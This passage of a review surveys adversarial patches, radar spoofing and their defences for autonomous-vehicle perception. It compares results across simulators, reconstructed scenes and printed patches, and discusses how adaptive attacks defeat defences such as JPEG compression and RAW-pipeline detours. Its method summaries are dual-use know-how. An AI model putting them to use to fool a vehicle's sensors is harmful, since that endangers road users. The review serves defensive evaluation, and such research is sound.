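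Average scores are also a poor measure of a spoofer's success. One false car directly ahead could cause a vehicle to brake, yet it would barely change an average over thousands of objects. Zhou and colleagues measured the general loss of accuracy and did not try to create or remove a particular object.

They propose that a fusion system should estimate how reliable each sensor is and compare the two. For a point at which the camera and radar give distances d_c and d_r, with uncertainties σ_c and σ_r, they suggest the measure

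e = |d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the camera gives 40 m with an uncertainty of 3 m, and the radar 25 m with an uncertainty of 0.5 m, e is about 4.3, a clear disagreement. The system still has to decide which sensor is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from earlier frames and trusting the sensor that fits the prediction better. This could catch a sudden ghost, but a false target that moves away slowly might shift the prediction with it. They have not yet built or tested the system.

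### What edited radar points leave out

Zhou and colleagues edited finished radar points, which assumes that the attack had already passed through the receiver, the Fourier transforms and the detection threshold. They defined the ghosts only by their number relative to the real points, so possibly no transmitter could produce them.

Direct editing can also make an attack look too weak. A strong false signal can hide or distort the echoes of real objects, but adding ghosts to a finished point cloud leaves every real point in place. Removing points at random does not reproduce noise jamming, which hides weak echoes before strong ones and may affect a whole direction at once.

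The small losses under radar attack therefore show how these models handle certain errors in a finished list of points. To estimate the models' resistance to spoofing, researchers would have to add the false signal before the radar's processing, using raw recordings where they exist, and then pass the resulting points to the fusion model. They could also test whether a physical check on the raw signal removes the false target before fusion.

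## Testing camera defences in simulators, reconstructed scenes and with printed patches

Camera researchers also have to decide at what stage of a test to add the attack. They can paste a patch into a finished image, place it in a simulated scene before the virtual camera captures the image, or print it and photograph it. This choice affects how strong attacks and defences appear, and sometimes which of them performs best.

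### Armory's baselines in the CARLA simulator

In the early 2020s, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), whose tools later passed to military users. GARD's test software, Armory, runs a chosen attack and defence on the same data and scores the result. Several of its tests use scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. The scores are now a historical baseline and are of little use for judging current models.

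Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* covers multi-object tracking, in which a program finds the objects in a video and follows each one from frame to frame. The overall score, HOTA, is roughly

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

where DetA measures detection and AssA measures how well the program links detections of the same object. All three run from 0 to 1. "Adversarial Patch" and "Robust DPatch" are two methods of computing a patch, and every row has a test size of 20.

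| Attack and defence | DetA, without → with patch | AssA, without → with patch | HOTA, without → with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Patch, no defence | 0.49 → 0.18 | 0.62 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.32 |
| Robust DPatch, no defence | 0.49 → 0.39 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.48 |
| Robust DPatch, JPEG compression | 0.34 → 0.24 | 0.53 → 0.51 | 0.42 → 0.34 |

The stronger patch cut the overall score from 0.55 to 0.32, almost entirely by making detection worse. The tracker linked the objects that were still detected nearly as well as before.

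JPEG compression did only harm in this test, although it seems a reasonable defence because it discards fine detail that a patch may depend on. With compression, the tracker scored 0.42 without an attack, lower than it scored under attack without compression.

Armory has no defended score for the stronger patch because that attack needs a gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the model's error, and Armory's version of JPEG compression did not fully allow the calculation. This limit of the test software would not stop a determined attacker. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) got round it by assuming, for the gradient only, that compression leaves the image unchanged. On a set of everyday photographs, compression had raised a detector's mAP under attack from 14.4 to 37.2 per cent. Against their adaptive attack, which took the compression into account, mAP was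 18.0 per cent, so most of the apparent protection had depended on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports tests on sets of 15 to 31 images. In one street-level test of 20 images, the stronger patch lowered mAP from 0.79 to 0.38 and raised false objects from about 4 to 43 per image. The mAP of a model that also received a depth image fell from 0.90 to 0.50. Overhead views were more vulnerable, with mAP falling from 0.65 to 0.05 for colour images alone and from 0.66 to 0.14 with depth. Compression lowered the scores of the colour-only models, attacked or not, but mostly helped the models with depth under attack. The tables give no error ranges, and with so few images, differences of a few hundredths mean little.

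Armory's larger *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* has a test size of 100. The stronger of its two attacks produced the attacker's chosen result in 99 per cent of cases, with and without a defence. The weaker attack succeeded in 56 per cent of cases without the defence and 61 per cent with it.

### Simulated billboards

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2024), in *CARLA-GEAR*, compared several defences in ten simulated situations, nine with patches on roadside billboards and one with a patch on the back of a truck. For each situation, the team rendered sets of 50 images with an optimised patch, with a random pattern and with no patch. They kept the camera positions and traffic the same, so any difference in a model's output came from the pattern.

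Three of the defences (Z-Mask, FPDA and HyperNeuron) look for unusually strong activity inside the network, which patches tend to cause. All three recognised attacked images well in most situations but did badly at two of the billboards and behind the truck. A developer who tested only the other seven billboards would have missed this.

The team also tested defences that remove the suspicious area. Z-Mask covers it, and local gradient smoothing (LGS) blurs regions where brightness changes abruptly. In six of the ten situations, the patch hardly affected a network that labels every pixel of the street scene, and the defences made the network's output worse. This matters because a car would run such a defence on every journey, while attacks would presumably be rare.

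The patches barely changed the usual mAP score for object detectors, even though their effect was plain in the images. Nesti and colleagues call for metrics designed for attacks. They did not test adaptive attacks.

### Pasted and rendered patches

In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) criticise a shortcut in simulator tests. The simulator renders an object with a plain coloured placeholder, like a green screen, and a separate program then finds the placeholder's corners in each rendered frame and pastes the patch over it. An error of a couple of pixels in locating the corners can noticeably change the pattern from one frame to the next, and the pasted pattern does not respond properly to the light in the scene. Phute and colleagues argue that the shortcut makes attacks look stronger, and defences weaker, than they are. The test images in *CARLA-GEAR* avoid this problem because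 Nesti and colleagues imported each finished patch into CARLA and rendered it with the rest of the scene.

Phute and colleagues built a system that renders the pattern as part of the scene, and used it to retest three published camouflage textures for cars (CAMOU, RAUCA and FCA). They also tested a texture of their own and a random one. The table shows how well the DETR detector found the car, from 0 (never) to 1 (perfectly). The first three columns show results from a fixed camera.

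| Texture | Clear noon | Night | Light fog | Close orbit | Wide orbit | Flyover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| The team's own | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

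The random texture hid the car completely at night, so the optimised textures' zeros in that column don't show that optimisation helped. With a moving camera, only RAUCA was clearly more effective than random colours. The team's own texture had hidden the car from a fixed position in all nine kinds of weather, but it did no better than random textures once the camera moved. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the published textures, since their designers had not optimised them against DETR.

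The team also sampled 100 of 5,400 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack method, and computed a new texture for each. In 14 of them, the detector missed the object even without an attack. In 40 of the other 86, the texture pushed the detection score below 0.5. The type of object mattered most. The attack succeeded in all 8 tests on traffic lights, 3 of 10 on stop signs, 1 of 10 on pedestrians and none of 10 on fire hydrants. The camera path mattered second most, with success rates ranging from 78 per cent for a fixed raised camera to 20 per cent for a flyover.

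These figures show that many attacks weaken when the camera moves, but not how much pasting distorts a result, because the main experiments do not compare pasted and rendered versions of the same patch or include a defence.

### Patches rendered into real photographs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, provide a comparison of that kind for traffic signs. They kept the real street and computed only the patch. Their collection contains 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. For each sign, they worked out the perspective from its corners or outline, and the lighting from its brightest and darkest areas. The program tilts a patch P to match the sign and then adjusts its colours:

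P′ = αP + β

Here α sets the contrast and β the brightness. The team photographed 11 signs in four settings, with and without a real patch, and used the 44 pairs of photographs to choose the calculation that came closest to the real patch's appearance. Two numbers per sign cannot represent a shadow across half the sign or the effects of the camera's own processing.

For comparison, the team ran a simple test common in earlier work, which places a drawing of a sign at random on a background. The attacker knew the detector and computed one patch for each of eleven types of sign. The table gives the share of previously detected signs that the detector missed or misread because of a patch 10 inches (25 cm) square.

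| Detector | Ordinary training, simple test (%) | Ordinary training, *REAP* (%) | Adversarial training, simple test (%) | Adversarial training, *REAP* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 | 39.2 | 43.9 | 5.1 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 | 38.9 | 73.4 | 12.7 |
| DINO | 56.9 | 28.0 | 22.6 | 0.1 |

The simple test overstated the attack's success in every comparison. It also understated the defence. For Faster R-CNN, adversarial training appeared to prevent 40 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the simple test, but it prevented 87 per cent in the more realistic one. Lighting explains much of the difference. When the team left out the lighting adjustment, attack success rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

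The rankings of detectors and sign types also differed between the two tests. YOLOF looked much more vulnerable than Faster R-CNN in the simple test, but the two were equally vulnerable in *REAP*. The types of sign that were easiest to attack in one test were often not the easiest in the other, so a developer could not use the simple test even to decide which signs need protection.

Hingun and colleagues then let the attacker compute a separate patch for each sign against the defended detector. The attack's success rate rose to 16.0 per cent for Faster R-CNN, 28.2 per cent for YOLOF and 2.7 per cent for DINO. This is a fair adaptive test because adversarial training adds no separate component that an attacker could bypass, although the patches existed only in software. The defence fails more often against larger patches. Two patches of 10 by 20 inches on one sign defeated the defended Faster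 R-CNN in 54 per cent of cases and the defended YOLOF in 64 per cent.

DINO's near-immunity is somewhat suspect. In a version of the test with 100 types of sign, the defended DINO missed 9.4 per cent of clean signs but only 1.8 per cent of signs with a small patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the patches seen in training. It may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, in which case a patch on a bare wall might make it report one. The study tested only attacks that hide or change real signs.

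### Attacks inside reconstructed places

A photograph shows a sign from only one position, so Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, photographed each real scene from many directions and turned the pictures into a three-dimensional model that a program can render from new viewpoints. The model represents the scene as small, soft-edged coloured blobs, using a technique called Gaussian splatting. The researchers add a patch by recolouring blobs on an object's surface and placing new ones there, with limits that stop the patch from floating away.

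They checked the method in seven real scenes, which contained three traffic signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They printed each patch, attached it to the object and took an average of about 300 photographs per scene. For each camera position, they also rendered the patch in the reconstruction and, separately, pasted a suitably tilted copy into an image of the clean scene. The table shows how often the patch made an image classifier give the attacker's chosen answer.

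| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed (%) | Pasted (%) | Reconstructed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 47.2 | 53.4 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
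| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |
| All | All | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

Yuan and Zhang report 99.3 per cent agreement between reconstruction and reality, but that figure compares only the two overall averages, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. The average error per row was about 6 points for the reconstruction and 19 for the pasted patch.

The table partly supports the criticism of pasting. From close up and at a steep angle, the pasted patch succeeded in 60 per cent of cases and the printed one almost never. In six of the eight rows, however, pasting made the attack look weaker than it was. A car usually has to recognise a sign from much farther away than 3 m, and beyond that distance pasting was closer to reality than the reconstruction, which overstated the attack's success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points.

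Yuan and Zhang treated the shorter distances as the reliable range and applied the method to 59 single-object scenes and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. Patches worked best near the view the attacker had designed them for and weakened as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes, the decline was steeper on one side than the other because a car passes a roadside sign along a single path. They validated the method on a classifier but tested two object detectors in the driving scenes, and they did not attach printed patches to those signs. They did not test any defences.

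### Photographs of printed patches

Printing a patch and photographing it gives the most direct evidence, but published tests differ greatly in what they measure. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) state in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that their patches achieve high success rates in the physical world. They give scores for digital images but only example pictures for the CARLA simulator and printed patches.

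The older *APRICOT*, by Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), is much more useful. For this dataset, 20 volunteers used their phones to take 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in public places. Each patch is meant to make a detector report a particular object that is not there, such as a person or a suitcase. The table shows how often patches succeeded against the detector they were designed for. Small patches fill less than 10 per cent of the image.

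| Detector | All patches, pasted (%) | All patches, printed (%) | Small patches, pasted (%) | Small patches, printed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 7 | 15 |
| RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| SSD | 23 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Much of the patches' lost effect after printing comes from their smaller size in the image. The pasted patches filled 5 to 25 per cent of the image, while a typical printed one filled about 2 per cent of the photograph. Among small patches, the printed ones fooled Faster R-CNN more often than the pasted ones. However, the rate of false detections of any kind fell with printing even among small patches, from 80 to 41 per cent for Faster R-CNN. Across patches of all sizes, most of the effect disappeared with printing, and RetinaNet went from the second most vulnerable detector to the least.

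### Defences trained on digital patches

Braunegg and colleagues also trained detectors to find the patches themselves. They trained the detectors on ordinary photographs with patches pasted in at random, then tested them on the printed patches. The table gives AP at an overlap of 50 per cent.

| Patches in the training images | Trained on patches and ordinary objects (%) | Trained on patches only (%) |
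|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial patterns | 94.3 | 73.9 |
| Adversarial patterns of varying strength | 93.7 | 61.5 |
| Random noise | 93.6 | 47.8 |

Training on synthetic data transferred very successfully to real photographs, and the last row shows why this was easy. A detector trained on squares and circles of random noise did practically as well as one trained on real attack patterns, provided it was also trained to recognise ordinary objects. It had learned to detect bright, busy shapes, so an attacker could probably avoid detection by using calmer colours. Braunegg and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test such an attack.

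*Segment and Complete*, a product of GARD, does include such an attack. Its defence uses a network to mark suspicious pixels. The network may miss part of a patch, so a second step fills in the shape before the patch is blacked out and the image goes to the object detector. If the patch is a square of side s, this step covers every square of that size that differs from the marked area by at most γs² pixels, where γ is a chosen fraction. The whole patch is therefore guaranteed to be covered as long as the network's error stays within that limit.

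On digital images, the undefended detector scored 49.0 per cent without a patch and 14.4 per cent with one. The table shows the detector's scores when the attacker targeted it and the defence together.

| Defence | mAP under adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4 |
| Marking network trained on a fixed set of patches | 18.7 |
| with adversarial training of the marking network | 40.5 |
| with shape completion | 44.0 |

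Training on 55,000 images with ready-made patches, without adversarial training or shape completion, gained only about 4 points. About three quarters of the total gain came from adversarial training, which attacks the patch-marking network as it learns and so forces it to recognise patches designed to evade it.

The test on printed patches was easier for the defence. Liu and colleagues retrained the marking network on 873 of the *APRICOT* photographs and tested it on the other 138, which show six different patches. With the defence, the share of photographs in which the patch made the detector report the intended object fell from 7.97 to 2.17 per cent, or from 11 photographs to 3. The training data were real photographs, so the test does not measure transfer from simulation, and the attacker designed the patches without knowing about the defence. An object detector that the team had adversarially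 trained on digital patches did slightly worse on the printed ones than the undefended detector.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such defences on the same digital images of people wearing or carrying patches that hide them from detectors. Without a defence, eleven detectors found people with an average AP of 31 per cent. The defences raised this to between 56 and 77 per cent. *Segment and Complete* reached 61 per cent, while NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard each reached about 76. Z-Mask averaged 57 per cent but fell to 6 per cent with one detector. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving vehicle. NAPGuard located patches most accurately but did not restore detection best.

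The team then printed 30 patches and photographed them at different distances, angles and light levels, producing 540 frames. The attacks weakened with distance, and AP without a defence rose from about 60 to 85 per cent. All the defences did worst when the patch roughly faced the camera, scoring 30 to 50 points lower than at other angles. An attacker would try to arrange that angle, so an average over all angles would overstate the protection.

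Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, but that defences with complex or random components hold up relatively well. According to *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), one set of clothes can defeat several defences in the physical world. Clothes can cover far more of a person than a patch does, and the defended detectors in *REAP* also failed mainly against large patterns.

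### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

Some patterns do not depend on a quirk that a network picked up in training. A stereo system estimates distance from two cameras mounted side by side. It looks for the same detail in both images and measures how far the detail has shifted, which engineers call the disparity d. The distance is

Z = fB/d

where f is the focal length in pixels and B the spacing between the cameras. With f = 1,000 pixels and B = 0.3 m, a disparity of 20 pixels means that the object is 15 m away.

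On most surfaces, only one shift makes the two images match, but evenly spaced stripes match again each time the shift changes by a full repeat of the pattern. If the stripes in this example repeat every 5 pixels, disparities of 15 and 25 pixels fit as well as 20, and the object could equally be 20 m or 12 m away. The system cannot tell which distance is right from the stripes alone, so it has to use something else, such as the object's edges or earlier frames.

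Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *DepthVanish* that repeated textures which mislead stereo systems in digital tests perform poorly as physical patches. In one example, the system estimated that a patch with a simply repeated pattern was 7.1 m away when it was 7 m away. More carefully structured patterns did mislead the system.

University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that regular visual patterns can make several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks misjudge distance. Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Fences and other regular structures can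 cause the same error without an attacker.

The team's defences address the ambiguity directly instead of adding more examples of bad patterns to the training data. For conventional algorithms, a software change recognises repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing a wrong match. The team also modified neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. This is a simple form of physics-informed design, and it should cover stripes that no training set contains. The team tested the defences in simulation and with a real vehicle on the university's closed test site. The university's announcement gives no error rates and does not mention patterns designed to evade the new check.

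## Using raw camera data and the image pipeline as a defence

A camera changes every pattern it records, which is one reason printed patches often work less well than digital ones. Some researchers have tried to use this as a defence by passing suspicious images through a camera's processing a second time. Others have shown that attackers can design attacks that account for that processing.

### From photons to a colour image

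The lens blurs the scene slightly before the light reaches the sensor. Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, write the RAW value of a pixel as

I = b + n_q + κ · min(e_s, n_d + n_I + e)

Here e is the number of electrons released by light, n_d the noise of the electronics and n_I the contribution of heat. A pixel holds at most e_s electrons, and any light beyond that limit is not recorded. The gain κ converts electrons into digital units, n_q is the error from digitising them, and the black level b is the value the sensor outputs in complete darkness.

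Photons arrive at random, so e itself fluctuates by about its square root. This is shot noise. Read noise comes from the electronics and does not depend on the light. The variances of the two add up:

σ² = e + σ_r²

Read noise hardly matters in bright light. But with a read noise σ_r of 5 electrons, a pixel that collects only 25 electrons fluctuates by about 7, or 28 per cent, compared with 20 per cent from shot noise alone.

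The image pipeline subtracts the black level, then fills in the missing colours and adjusts the picture. Afterwards it converts the result to a standard colour format and often shrinks and compresses it. The details vary between manufacturers, who usually keep them secret.

Each stage of the image pipeline can change a fine pattern. If pixels along a row alternate between 100 and 110, a noise filter that adds half of each pixel's value to a quarter of each neighbour's gives 105 everywhere, and the pattern disappears. A sharpening filter that doubles each pixel's distance from this local average of 105 gives 95 and 115, which makes the pattern twice as strong. Shrinking the image by keeping every second pixel leaves only the 100s or only the 110s, which also removes the pattern. A pattern that is harmful with one camera can therefore be harmless with another that processes images differently.

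### Sending an image back through a camera

Zhang, Dong and Heide argue that an attack pattern added to a finished image does not belong to the natural range of RAW data, so a detour through RAW should remove it. Their defence has three parts. A small network, F, estimates the RAW data from which the image could have come. A second network, G, and a conventional software pipeline, S, each turn this estimate back into a colour image, and the program mixes the two results:

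I = 0.7 · G(F(I′)) + 0.3 · S(F(I′))

The learned pipeline mainly suppresses the attack pattern, and the conventional one restores fine detail. The classifier or detector that receives the mixture needs no retraining. The team trained F and G on 20,000 pairs of RAW and colour images from a phone and a Canon camera, without any attacked images.

The main test used ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the classifier ResNet-101. The table gives the share of attacked images that ResNet-101 classified correctly. PGD could change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels. The last column gives results for an attack that replaces any step without a usable gradient with an approximation.

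| Defence | PGD (%) | DeepFool (%) | Approximated gradient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 21.7 | 53.2 | 0.1 |
| Rebuilding from a random sample of pixels | 44.4 | 47.7 | 6.4 |
| Random resizing and padding | 27.8 | 73.1 | 2.7 |
| Learned noise removal (HGD) | 50.1 | 64.3 | 0.0 |
| Displacing pixels, then smoothing | 34.9 | 76.0 | 1.9 |
| Learned compression (ComDefend) | 48.4 | 63.7 | 0.0 |
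| RAW detour | 66.2 | 72.0 | 14.3 |
| RAW detour, repeated at random | 59.0 | 68.8 | 38.9 |

The defence also outperformed the others on different tasks. Against PGD attacks of the same strength, an object detector on the Pascal VOC photographs reached an mAP of 60 per cent, compared with 47 for the best alternative. When every pixel of the COCO photographs was labelled, the overlap with the correct labels was 50 per cent, compared with 42. However, the published tables cover only attacked images, so they do not show how much accuracy, if any, the detour loses on ordinary images, and a vehicle would have to take the detour on every frame.

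Two further experiments tested whether RAW data mattered. When the team trained F and G on synthetic RAW data instead of real recordings, accuracy under PGD fell from 66 to 47 per cent. When the team ended the detour at later stages of the pipeline instead of at RAW, accuracy fell steadily. Under DeepFool, it dropped from 70 per cent for RAW to 54 per cent for a nearly finished image.

Zhang, Dong and Heide conclude that the defence relies on the statistics of real sensors. Another explanation is that a longer processing path discards more of the image's fine detail, including the attack. The synthetic data were also crude, consisting of shrunken colour images rearranged into a filter mosaic, with artificial Gaussian noise added. *SNIC* (2025), which describes a calibrated model of sensor noise, points out that Gaussian noise of constant strength cannot accurately reproduce the noise of a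 digital sensor. The drop to 47 per cent is therefore evidence against crude synthetic RAW data, but not against data with realistic shot and read noise.

### An opponent who knows about the detour

In the PGD and DeepFool columns, the attacker targeted only the classifier. In a supplement, Zhang, Dong and Heide also let the attacker calculate gradients through the learned parts of the defence. Accuracy under PGD then fell to 1.8 per cent with the learned pipeline alone, but stayed at 64 per cent when the conventional pipeline was included, because that software provides no gradient.

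This protection came largely from obstructing the attacker's gradient calculation. Once the attacker approximated the missing gradient, accuracy dropped to 14.3 per cent. *All You Need is RAW* countered this by repeating the detour a random number of times, between 0 and 20, and adding a little noise on each pass. This raised accuracy against this attack to 38.9 per cent but lowered it by 3 to 7 points against PGD and DeepFool. It also takes about ten passes per image on average. The paper's main results table combines the 38.9 per cent from the repeated version with the higher scores from the single-pass version, although neither version achieved both.

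Even 38.9 per cent is probably too favourable, because Zhang, Dong and Heide do not report testing an attack that averages the gradient over many runs, which *Keep It Real* (2025) describes as the usual answer to a randomised defence. Recent results on other methods of cleaning images also suggest that the figure is too favourable. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which studies images given to AI agents, attackers who knew the defence cut accuracy from 40.0 to 8.3 per cent when the defence was JPEG compression and from 39.6 to 12.1 per cent when it was added noise. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks designed against one stand-in cleaning method also worked against related methods, so keeping the exact method secret may not help much.

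### Attacks made for one type of camera

Heide had already helped to show that a pipeline without a gradient does not reliably stop attacks. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) trained networks to imitate closed hardware processors, then used those networks to design attacks. They compared two automotive processors, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali C71, with two simple software pipelines. All four fed the same type of classifier, adjusted to camera output. They displayed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor, recorded them with a real camera and altered the RAW data before processing.

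They also designed attacks to fool one pipeline without changing the others' outputs. The table gives the success rate on the intended pipeline, followed by the highest rate at which the same altered images fooled any other pipeline.

| Intended pipeline | Ordinary attack (%) | Effect elsewhere (%) | Camera-specific attack (%) | Effect elsewhere (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 93.5 | 39.7 | 92.2 | 4.3 |
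| ARM Mali C71 | 94.4 | 34.3 | 93.8 | 4.8 |
| Software with noise filter | 97.3 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 4.7 |
| Software without noise filter | 98.2 | 40.4 | 98.2 | 4.8 |

An opponent would need access to the inside of the camera to alter RAW data in this way. In a more realistic test, the researchers added the pattern to the picture on the monitor, so it passed through a real lens and sensor. They could then target one of two lenses. The attack had about 90 per cent success through the targeted lens and less than 10 per cent effect through the other. However, the monitor still stood squarely in front of the camera, and each picture had its own pattern.

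These results suggest a defence that Phan and colleagues did not test. A vehicle could process the same RAW data with two different pipelines and compare the outputs. The outputs would disagree if an attack was made for one pipeline, but not if it works with many cameras.

### Printed patches in front of six cameras

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, developed attacks that work across different cameras. They printed patches meant to hide a person from the YOLOv5 detector and photographed them with a Sony camera, a Canon camera and four phones, taking 20 pictures per patch with each device. One earlier patch design succeeded in 0 to 35 per cent of the pictures, depending on the camera, and another in 0 to 5 per cent. Patches designed with a model of the image pipeline succeeded in 90 to 100 per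 cent.

Modelling the pipeline made the team's patch more effective only when the design process searched for the camera settings that weakened the patch most and then improved the patch against them. The resulting patch succeeded in 96 per cent of pictures, compared with 70 per cent without any camera model and 68 per cent with randomly varied camera settings. A defender who tests patches under random camera settings may therefore underestimate the threat.

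The table shows how often the printed patches still worked against three defences.

| Defence | No camera model (%) | Random settings (%) | Worst-case settings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 68.3 | 95.8 |
| JPEG compression | 90.8 | 89.2 | 93.3 |
| *Segment and Complete* | 70.0 | 68.3 | 95.8 |
| Adversarial training on the worst-case patch | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Compression made two of the three patches more effective, and *Segment and Complete*, which blacks out suspected patches, made no difference. Adversarial training nearly eliminated the attack, but Wei and colleagues tested it only with patches they had already printed, not with any designed against the retrained detector. In the digital test, that detector also found people with patches more reliably (96.3 per cent AP) than people without them (84.6 per cent). Like the defended DINO in *REAP*, it may have learned to treat a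 patch as evidence of an object.

Wei and colleagues did not test the RAW detour, and its rationale does not extend easily to printed patches. A digital attack pattern never passed through a sensor, so reconstructing plausible RAW data may leave it out. A printed patch reflects real light, so the camera records it in genuine RAW data, just as it records the wall behind it. The detour might still blur the patch, but no more selectively than any other filter would.

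### The pipeline in vehicle security research

*SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 papers on security and 35 on robustness to natural disturbances. Only 5 of the security papers concern the processing between sensor and perception software, compared with 14 on the physical scene and 15 on the sensor. Of those five, only *All You Need is RAW* deals purely with defence. The review suggests that its method could also weaken attacks that use projected or printed patterns, though it was tested only digitally.

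They rated 38 attacks by impact and feasibility, following the automotive security standard ISO 21434. Thirteen received a high rating, and 11 of these act on the scene or the sensor. Four of them use flickering light, which leaves stripes in the image because many sensors read it line by line. One proposed countermeasure is to randomise the readout. The four attacks on the processing stage, including the one by Phan and colleagues, received a medium rating.

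Kühr and colleagues found no security research on colour filters, although car cameras often use special ones, such as filters with clear pixels in place of green. They also found that security researchers and image-processing researchers rarely draw on each other's work. Engineers who improve images for night driving seldom consider whether an attacker could exploit the new processing.

The reviewers demonstrated one link between the fields with a small camera and a real stop sign 10 m away. A laser beside the sign, aimed at the camera, saturated part of the image, and the detector missed the sign. High dynamic range imaging, which combines exposures of different lengths, brought the detection score back to 0.99, because the short exposure kept pixels below the limit e_s, beyond which no later processing can recover the scene. However, the laser also made the detector report a building as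 a train, and this error remained with a score of 0.97. The demonstration used one stationary scene and one light source.

### Synthetic RAW data and impossible noise

Physical noise models have improved the training and testing of detectors in poor light. The simplest way to imitate darkness is to divide all pixel values by a constant, but this also divides the noise and leaves too little of it. Dividing a signal of 10,000 electrons with a noise of 100 by 100 gives 100 electrons with a noise of 1, while a real pixel with 100 electrons has a shot noise of 10. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) corrects for this in RAW data. In most comparisons, a person detector scored about the same on the corrected images as on real dark ones, and images darkened by division alone matched reality less well. Real and synthetic scores still differed when the test required very precise bounding boxes.

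Synthetic RAW data can also replace some expensive recordings. *ReRAW* (2025) converts labelled driving images into estimated RAW data for a particular sensor. Three detectors trained on a mixture of these and real RAW images did better on real recordings, by day and by night, than detectors first trained on ordinary colour images. *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) models read, shot, banding and digitisation noise, and reports gains of up to 62 per cent in AP. These experiments measure performance in natural darkness and on particular sensors. They do not test real patches in front of a camera, so they support the noise models but not a defence built on them.

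Noise can also reveal a manipulated image. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes a method that averages the noise in many pictures from one camera to isolate a fixed pattern unique to its sensor. If the noise in a new image does not correlate with that pattern, the image probably came from another source or was altered. Another check uses shot noise, whose variance grows with brightness. *ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-generated pictures lack this relation, but that an attacker can forge it by converting a picture to estimated RAW data, adding realistic noise and processing it again. The forged pictures evaded a broad range of deepfake detectors.

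In a vehicle, such checks could detect false image data fed into the cable between camera and computer. Kühr and colleagues rate this attack as low risk because it needs experts and special equipment. The checks would not detect a printed patch, because the camera records it with the same shot noise and sensor pattern as any other surface of equal brightness.

Patches pasted into synthetic training images lack the noise and processing of the surrounding picture, so a detector could learn to spot that mismatch instead of the patch itself. To avoid this, a simulator has to add the patch to the light from the scene before computing the blur, noise and image processing.

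## Spoofing trials on real automotive radars

Spoofing attacks are harder to test on a real radar than adversarial patches are on a real camera, which takes only a printer and a phone. A transmitted false echo has to arrive at the radar within nanoseconds of the intended moment, and few teams have published radar trials. Three of the four main trials here used transmitted signals: the test-car experiments in *Who is in Control?*, the wireless attack in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* and the MadRadar trials by Hunt and colleagues. In *Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection*, Akinwale, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe the fourth, mmVeil, which used the echoes of moving metal reflectors to hide an intruder from a security radar.

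| Trial | Radar under attack | Setting | What the attacker had to know | What the radar reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
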